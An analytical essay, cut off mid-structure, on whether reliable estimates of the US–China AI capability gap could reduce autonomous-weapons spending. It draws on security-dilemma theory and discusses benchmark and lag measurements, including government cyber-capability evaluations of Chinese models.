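# Verifying which state leads in AI, and whether knowing it could reduce military spending

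## The claim that knowing who leads in AI could lower arms spending

The United States and China are the world's two largest military spenders and the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. Both are investing in autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's help, and neither knows exactly how good the other's AI is. This uncertainty may raise military spending, because a government that cannot rule out a strong rival has a reason to arm as if it faced one. This is the basis for the claim that governments could spend less on autonomous weapons if they could establish with confidence which state leads in AI, and by how much. They might not do so, however, because better information could also frighten a government into spending more, or lead it to put the same money into other arms.

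The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, 2.8 times China's estimated $336 billion. In real terms, US spending fell 7.5 percent from the previous year, while Chinese spending rose 7.4 percent.

Autonomous weapons account for only part of these sums, but the United States now has separate institutions for them. The Pentagon requested most of its drone and autonomy money for fiscal 2027 for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials in charge want the command to reach initial capability by 1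 October 2027, but Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

Senior US defence officials have said that the United States may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer's first suggested question for Congress is how far those competitors have got.

### Frontier models and autonomous weapons

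A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a multi-step task, while a narrow system does a single job, such as picking out vehicles in aerial photographs. Few models stay at the frontier for long, so any statement about who leads needs a date. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, also American. By mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it was ninth on the same ranking because American companies had released newer models.

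The claim also depends on being able to measure who leads, and informed people disagree even on the rough picture. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, while Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, called the race "neck and neck" (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). A state can count a rival's planes and missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Rendall and his coauthors regard existing assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, and they expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. In the worst case, two states go to war,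 each believing that it has a good chance of winning.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to do this since the early 1990s. It detects a transmitting enemy radar, flies at it and destroys it, without an operator choosing the radar beforehand. A remotely piloted drone may look much the same from the ground, but a person steers it over a radio link, watches its camera feed and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the American definition, set out in a Pentagon directive that was then under review. The Harpy is about three decades older than today's frontier models, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing one.

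A range of weapons falls between the Harpy and the piloted drone. The Pentagon's directive classifies them by the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. In a semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", the operator selects the target or group of targets and the weapon carries out the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it.

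The same aircraft can fall on either side of these lines. According to Just Security, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. A rival would have trouble judging from outside whether the weapon is autonomous, because that depends partly on a rule in the owner's procedures.

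Militaries want autonomy partly for reasons that have little to do with any estimate of the enemy's AI, the clearest being jamming. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an account that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that navigates on its own and guides itself through the last stretch of its flight no longer needs the signal. The paper distinguishes this kind of autonomy from the autonomous choice of targets, but budget lines for "autonomy" may well include both.

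### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for the idea that states arm out of fear and frighten each other by arming. The steps that one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. His main example is naval. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British in turn thought it could only be for use against them.

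A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, shows how the dilemma leads to spending. Britain was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and Russia might build one too. According to the memorandum, if both countries built, the advantages might cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". But if Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off, so building was the better choice. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, which would have cost nothing.

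Uncertainty about a rival can lead a government to spend more on arms. The government can prepare for the most likely case or for the most dangerous plausible one, which is called worst-case planning. Jervis argues that officials who do not understand the security dilemma believe that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by adding arms. They assume the only drawback is the money spent, and overlook that the rival will see the new weapons but not the doubt that led to them, and will order more of its own. Jervis called his account of this process the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) treats the security dilemma, in which states with compatible basic goals can still end up in competition and at war, as the model's rational foundation.

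A state that could survive being cheated or attacked by surprise is under less pressure to match every purchase its rival makes, because it has a margin of time and error. Officials can disagree fiercely about how large that margin is. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents held that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead for a while. Advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A better estimate of Soviet progress would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what a lead would mean.

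### The argument in five premises

Set out as an argument, the claim about AI and arms spending has five premises:

1. It is possible to define relative AI capability and to estimate it.
2. The people who must act on the estimate can trust it.
3. A lead in AI is informative about military strength.
4. Part of the spending on autonomous weapons insures against uncertainty about the rival.
5. When the uncertainty falls, governments cut that part, instead of exploiting the lead or racing to catch up.

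The claim that knowing who leads in AI could lower arms spending depends on all of its premises. Even an excellent measurement of who leads won't change military budgets if ministers distrust it or consider it irrelevant to war.

Suppose a defence ministry would buy 10,000 autonomous drones based on its most likely estimate of a rival's AI, but buys 15,000 because its analysts cannot rule out that the rival is far better. The claim that knowing who leads could lower spending applies only to the extra 5,000. The ministry would still need the other 10,000, however good its intelligence became, because of the rival's probable strength, jamming and the length of its coastline. It would drop the extra 5,000 only if the new information were also reassuring. If the rival turned out to be far better, the ministry would still have a reason to buy them.

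The premise about what governments do when uncertainty falls covers two situations, because the same estimate reaches both the leader and the follower. A leader that learns how far ahead it is might relax, or it might press its advantage. Jervis warns that a state whose safety comes from being stronger than others is in a position to exploit them, which gives its more vulnerable neighbours reason to arm. A follower learns that it is behind, and may react as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says militaries watching the war in Ukraine did. They moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones because they had seen drones prove decisive there.

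### Three things that "spending less" can mean

The argument's conclusion is about autonomous weapons. Total military spending is a different quantity, and one can fall without the other.

A fall in total military spending would be the strongest evidence for the claim, and also the easiest to misread, because spending can fall for other reasons. US military spending fell in 2025, but SIPRI attributes the drop mainly to a sharp reduction in military aid to other countries and does not link it to any new estimate of Chinese AI. *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*, in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, quotes Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's programme on military expenditure, as expecting the decline to be short-lived because Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

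Governments can also buy fewer autonomous weapons without reducing total military spending, by buying other weapons instead. By SIPRI's count, the United States allocated $13.9 billion in 2025 to its Virginia-class attack submarines alone, and money taken from a drone programme could go there. The switch could even raise total spending. Part of the case for the new American command is that cheap drones can defeat expensive older weapons, and Vincent quotes "winning the cost exchange" from its mission statement. A ministry that gave up cheap drones might have to pay more to get the same military effect from ships and aircraft. The switch could still be worthwhile if the money were better used. A United Nations document on the militarization of AI records the worry that past arms races led governments to spend heavily while setting their priorities badly.

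The remaining possibility is that spending still rises, but more slowly than it otherwise would have. This is hard to detect, because nobody can observe the budget that a less well-informed government would have passed, but it may matter a great deal. Scholars often define an arms race by abnormal growth in military budgets. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites one such definition, by Wallace, under which annual growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent in real terms, against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. By that standard, China's 7.4 percent growth in 2025 was fast but short of an arms race, though other scholars draw the line elsewhere or give no number. A budget of $100 billion reaches about $176 billion after five years if it grows at 12 percent a year, and about $134 billion at 6 percent. A government that moved from the faster path to the slower one would no longer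 meet Wallace's definition and would spend $42 billion less in the fifth year, though its budget would still have grown by a third.

### Private confidence and shared knowledge

Either one government or both could know who leads in AI. Suppose American analysts become sure, from their own tests and secret intelligence, that the best Chinese systems are well behind. Washington could then cut some of the military spending it maintains as insurance. But Beijing would not know what the Americans had concluded and would still see American weapons, so it would have the same reasons as before to plan for the worst.

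Shared knowledge is more demanding because it requires both governments to hold roughly the same estimate and each to know that the other holds it. The second condition matters because a state arms partly in response to what it thinks its rival believes. A government that considers itself safely ahead may still worry about a rival that wrongly thinks it could win.

States can turn private confidence about who leads into shared knowledge only if at least one of them reveals evidence. In a general discussion of arms control, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that openness might calm a competitor but might also reveal vulnerabilities in a state's own forces, so states hesitate to offer it (CNAS, 2022). Evidence of a lead in AI may also help the follower catch up.

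The knowledge the claim requires depends on whose spending is supposed to fall. If only one government is to cut, its own confidence about who leads might be enough, provided its ministers and legislators share it. If both sides are to cut, the rival must also have the trust described in the second premise. Jervis thought inspection could do much here when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of new dangers. He added that even perfect inspection could not guarantee that the other side would not later develop aggressive intentions and the means to act on them.

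## What it means for one state to lead in AI

An AI capability lead is the margin by which one state's best AI systems outperform another's, on a stated measure and at a stated date. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the audit office of the US Congress, calls a nation competitive only on an indicator that the analyst has chosen, and treats developing AI and using it as separate paths. Two officials who agree on every fact about American and Chinese AI can therefore disagree about who leads if they use different measures.

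### Six kinds of lead

When people say a state leads in AI, they usually mean that it has the best released model, the one that outsiders can use and test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

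The best unreleased model may be stronger than the best released one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. A comparison of released models in March would have missed it.

A state can also lead in total compute, the processing power it has for training and running models. Compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once and how fast they run. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, gives an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

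Cost per task is another way to compare models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester that ranks models on its Intelligence Index, calculates it by dividing the total cost of running its tests by the number of tasks in them. A slightly weaker model that costs a tenth as much may be more useful for a job that has to be done a million times.

Breadth of use is how much work people give a state's models. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). OpenRouter counts only its own traffic, so this is weak evidence about worldwide use.

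Finally, a state may be stronger in one domain than in general. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025. In cyber operations, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, it matched an American model from February 2026. Those findings, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), put the model about six months behind in general and a little over four in cyber. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.)

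### A state both ahead and behind

China's position in the second half of 2026 is hard to judge. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, on the Intelligence Index. It cost $0.94 per task, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also ranked first in a contest to design attractive web pages. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model, as scaling01 points out.

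Moonshot also suspended new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve everyone who wanted the model, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises an article in the South China Morning Post. The weakness of Chinese chips is part of the difficulty. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip, performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which is several years old.

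China did better at putting AI to use. It had the most-used model on OpenRouter, and in Stanford University's annual survey it was ahead in robots, while the United States led in private investment and number of models (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026)). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that China has a strong position in device manufacturing and tight control over the supply of magnets and batteries. Some of this difference is deliberate. According to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, American labs have bet on models that need enormous compute, while China has bet on open development and rapid deployment, partly because US export controls limit its supply of chips.

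These positions can change quickly. Huxiu reports that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. On that comparison, China had lost its price advantage and fallen further behind in performance.

Which of these leads matters to a defence planner depends on the threat. A planner worried about cyberattacks would want to know how skilled the rival's models are at them and how many copies it could run. That includes unreleased models, since a state at war has no reason to use only its public ones. A planner worried about swarms of cheap drones would want to know whether the rival has a model small enough to run on board and whether its factories can produce the motors and batteries, and would learn little about either from FrontierMath scores.

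Breadth of use probably matters least. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot publishes its trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it. The Pentagon can download it as easily as the Chinese army can, so its popularity gives Beijing no exclusive advantage. Even if a lead in AI is also a military lead, an overall ranking is only a starting point for these planners.

### Points, percentages and months

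Even if leading means having the best released model, the size of a lead depends on how it is measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out within a day of each other in April 2026. That month they scored 60 and 52 on the Intelligence Index, a gap of 8 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-June, Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests, and the same models, unchanged, scored 55 and 44, a gap of 11 points.

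In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, down from 9 percent in May. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index to harder tests, most of them private, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. The leader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) suggests that Bloomberg used a different ranking, LiveBench. A minister could therefore have read accurate reports in the same month that the gap was the smallest on record and that it had quadrupled.

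Percentage gaps between scores can also mislead, because they depend on where a scale has its zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 6 percent below GPT-5.5 on that scale and 37 percent below it on CAISI's, but neither percentage measures how much worse the model is at any task.

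### Converting a score into odds

CAISI's scale has a more definite meaning, which comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for examinations. If one pupil sits a hard paper and another an easy one, their raw marks are not comparable. IRT deals with this by estimating the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI treats models as the pupils and test tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

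p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. A model whose ability exceeds the task's difficulty will usually succeed, but never with certainty.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging it gives

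p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two AI models attempt the same task, the ratio of the leader's odds of success to the follower's is e raised to the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty, δ, cancels out. A single number can therefore express the lead, but this relies on the strong assumption that the leader's odds are the same multiple of the follower's on every task, easy or hard.

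The predictions depend only on differences between θ and δ, so the analyst can choose the scale's zero and the size of its unit. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess Elo ratings. One unit of θ is then about 174 points, and the odds ratio is 10^(gap / 400).

CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and the American model GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 1 to 14, which is a success rate of about 7 percent. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 9 to 14, which is a success rate of about 39 percent.

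| Leader solves the task | Follower solves it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 11 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.9 |

CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Every row of the table describes the same 460-point lead, but the difference in scores ranges from under 1 percentage point to 51. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, which leaves little difference between their scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90. PortBench, which CAISI has not published, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored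 44.

A saturated test can even rank a weaker model above a stronger one. In CAISI's later tests, GLM-5.2 got 97.8 percent on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview got 95.0, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, which requires models to build attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. Tests that are too hard also hide differences. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, though the second was far more capable.

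The factor of 14 does not appear in the published percentages. On PortBench, the leader's odds of success are only about 4.5 times the follower's, partly because a test mixes tasks of different difficulty. In a test of 100 tasks, for example, both models might nearly always solve 40 and never solve 20. On each of the other 40, the leader might succeed 90 percent of the time and the follower 39 percent, as in the table, which puts the leader's odds at 14 times the follower's. Over the whole test, the leader would solve about 76 tasks and the follower about 56, so the leader's overall odds would be only 2.5 times the follower's.

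The rest probably arises because the statistical model wrongly assumes that ability is one number. Ho and colleagues use a similar model, with an extra parameter for how sharply each test separates strong AI models from weak ones. They found that some Claude models did better than expected from their overall ability on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The 7 and 39 percent above are therefore predictions for a typical task, and a planner interested in cyber operations should not rely on them. CAISI fits a separate scale for that domain.

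### Reading a lag off a trend line

A lag expresses a lead in time, as the number of months since the leader's best model performed as well as the follower's best model does now. Because new models arrive in jumps, an older American model seldom has exactly the same score as the follower's best model. Analysts therefore usually fit a line to the leader's scores over time and find the date at which it reaches the follower's current score.

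Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record on its index when they were released. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scored 149.2. The line passed that level in mid-July 2025, so the lag was about nine months. CAISI, using its own tests and trend line, estimated a lag of eight months. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, a level the line had reached five months earlier, in the second week of February. Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2. That uncertainty alone means the model's lag could be anywhere from seven and a half months to almost eleven.

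The choice of index can affect the estimated lag more than the margin of error does. scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models just above and just below it, and found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index but 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index.

A lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's own pace, so a follower that is five months behind may take more or less than five months to catch up. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between 8.5 and 11 months after its launch. A lag also grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, which helps explain why Epoch's figures for China since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months.

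The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when the leader is improving faster. If progress is steady, the gap in points is the leader's pace multiplied by the lag. The record on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year among models of the older type. It has risen by 14 a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. A follower eight months behind was 4 points behind at the old pace and is more than 9 points behind at the new one. Even if it had cut its lag to six months, it would now be 7 points behind.

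The effect on the odds is stronger, because each extra point multiplies the odds instead of adding to them. On a scale like CAISI's, if the leader gains 300 points a year, a follower eight months behind trails by 200 points, and the leader's odds of success on any task are about three times the follower's. If the leader's pace doubles and the lag stays at eight months, the gap is 400 points and the leader's odds are ten times the follower's. An intelligence report that put the lag at eight months in both years would be correct, but a minister who read only that figure would conclude that nothing had changed.

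## Testing the rival's released models

A rival's released models are the easiest part of its AI to measure. A foreign government can test an open-weight model on any task without the developer's cooperation. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

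### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine tests in five domains: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which a Chinese model happened to do badly. Two are held out, meaning their tasks are not public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model on them. These are PortBench, the program-rewriting test, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

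The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is one of the two American models that scored level with V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own results.

| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
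| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro does about as well as Opus 4.6. It is slightly ahead on four, one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in published software. It is 14 to 17 points behind on the first three, which are the two held-out tests and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 difficult hacking exercises. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a sample. Because CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally, these three tests make up half of V4 Pro's result. They account for most of the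 disagreement between the two-month and eight-month figures.

The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek's report left out the tests on which its model does worst, so DeepSeek need not have misreported anything. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its own set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond.

Measuring a country's lag from one model also requires assuming that the model is the country's best. V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro came out. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 149.2 for V4 Pro. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that difference equals about two months of progress. The margins of error overlap, so Kimi K2.6 may not have been better, but CAISI could have reported a shorter lag if it had tested that model.

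Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the same gap between public and held-out test results. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on the held-out PortBench, with 42 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 percent. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent.

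### Tests of hacking ability

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier when it came out on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. A week later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published much weaker results for it in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

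The institutes used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and then builds the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

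The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A complete attack has 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 may be more dangerous than its average suggests, because it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest American models did so in six and seven. If one in ten is Kimi K3's true success rate, an attacker who could try ten times unnoticed would have about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real networks are harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a way in.

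These comparisons support a large American lead in hacking in July, but they are weak evidence of how much time that lead represents. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Its overall cyber score, which CAISI would use to estimate a lag, therefore rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

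UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses broader evidence to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It gives results for 70 short tasks, ranging from novice exercises to problems requiring ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as one released five months before. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, but they may be the better guide to real operations, in which a model has to carry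 out a long plan without losing track of it.

UK AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

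In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited GLM-5.3 as evidence that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The models' dates suggest that the lead has shrunk but not collapsed. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months later, which is at the short end of UK AISI's range.

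### Leaderboards and indexes

Estimates for general capability vary more. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a site where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading American model, was 39 points ahead of Dola-Seed 2.0, the leading Chinese one.

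Those 39 points are more meaningful as odds than as a percentage. On a chess scale, they make the odds of winning 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so voters who had a preference would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time. On CAISI's tests a month later, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponded to a factor of about 14 in the odds. The two comparisons used different models, but most of the contrast probably arises because Arena's visitors tend to ask questions that both models can answer well, while CAISI's tasks are hard enough to show the difference between models.

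Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages suggest that China is closing the gap with the US quickly. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and was 6 percent that month, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It fell to 3 percent in October, which China Daily links to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. The trend in these figures is more informative than their level, as long as the tests stay the same. But scores also converge as models approach the maximum score on a test, even if the follower is no closer in ability.

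Epoch AI's index reduces this problem by allowing for the difficulty of each test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of about four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had measured in October 2025. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which an analyst could defensibly describe as four months by comparing release dates, or as nearly seven months by using the trend of 14 points a year. An analyst could also defend eight and a half months, the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose scores differ by about the same amount.

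### Chinese estimates

Chinese experts generally describe a smaller gap. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the government-run research body China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better at tasks in Chinese.

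Neither man gave test results in the article, and China Daily is a state newspaper, so these are informed opinions from one side of the rivalry. They don't conflict with the published tests, however. Zhang's estimate of two to three months matches DeepSeek's own results and the Intelligence Index, on which scaling01 found that Kimi K3 lagged the American trend by 2.9 months. Yu's remark about language points to a real omission in the American tests, because none of CAISI's nine measures how well a model works in Chinese. A Chinese ministry that wanted a model to read intercepted messages or draft orders would care more about its Chinese than about its score on Stanford's mathematics tournament.

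The most detailed comparisons from the Chinese side come from the developers themselves. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the tests measured vision or work as an agent, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. The tests included little difficult mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology or long documents. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was among the best models for coding, but they cannot show that it was better overall than its rivals.

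Some Chinese readers also see American estimates as part of the rivalry. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) republished a Chinese magazine's translation of a report in which the Center for a New American Security put China 3 to 12 months behind. The magazine's editors introduced the report as a product of confrontational thinking and warned that it did not represent objective fact. The report found the leading Chinese models only 5 to 10 percentage points behind on a difficult coding test.

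### Why the estimates disagree

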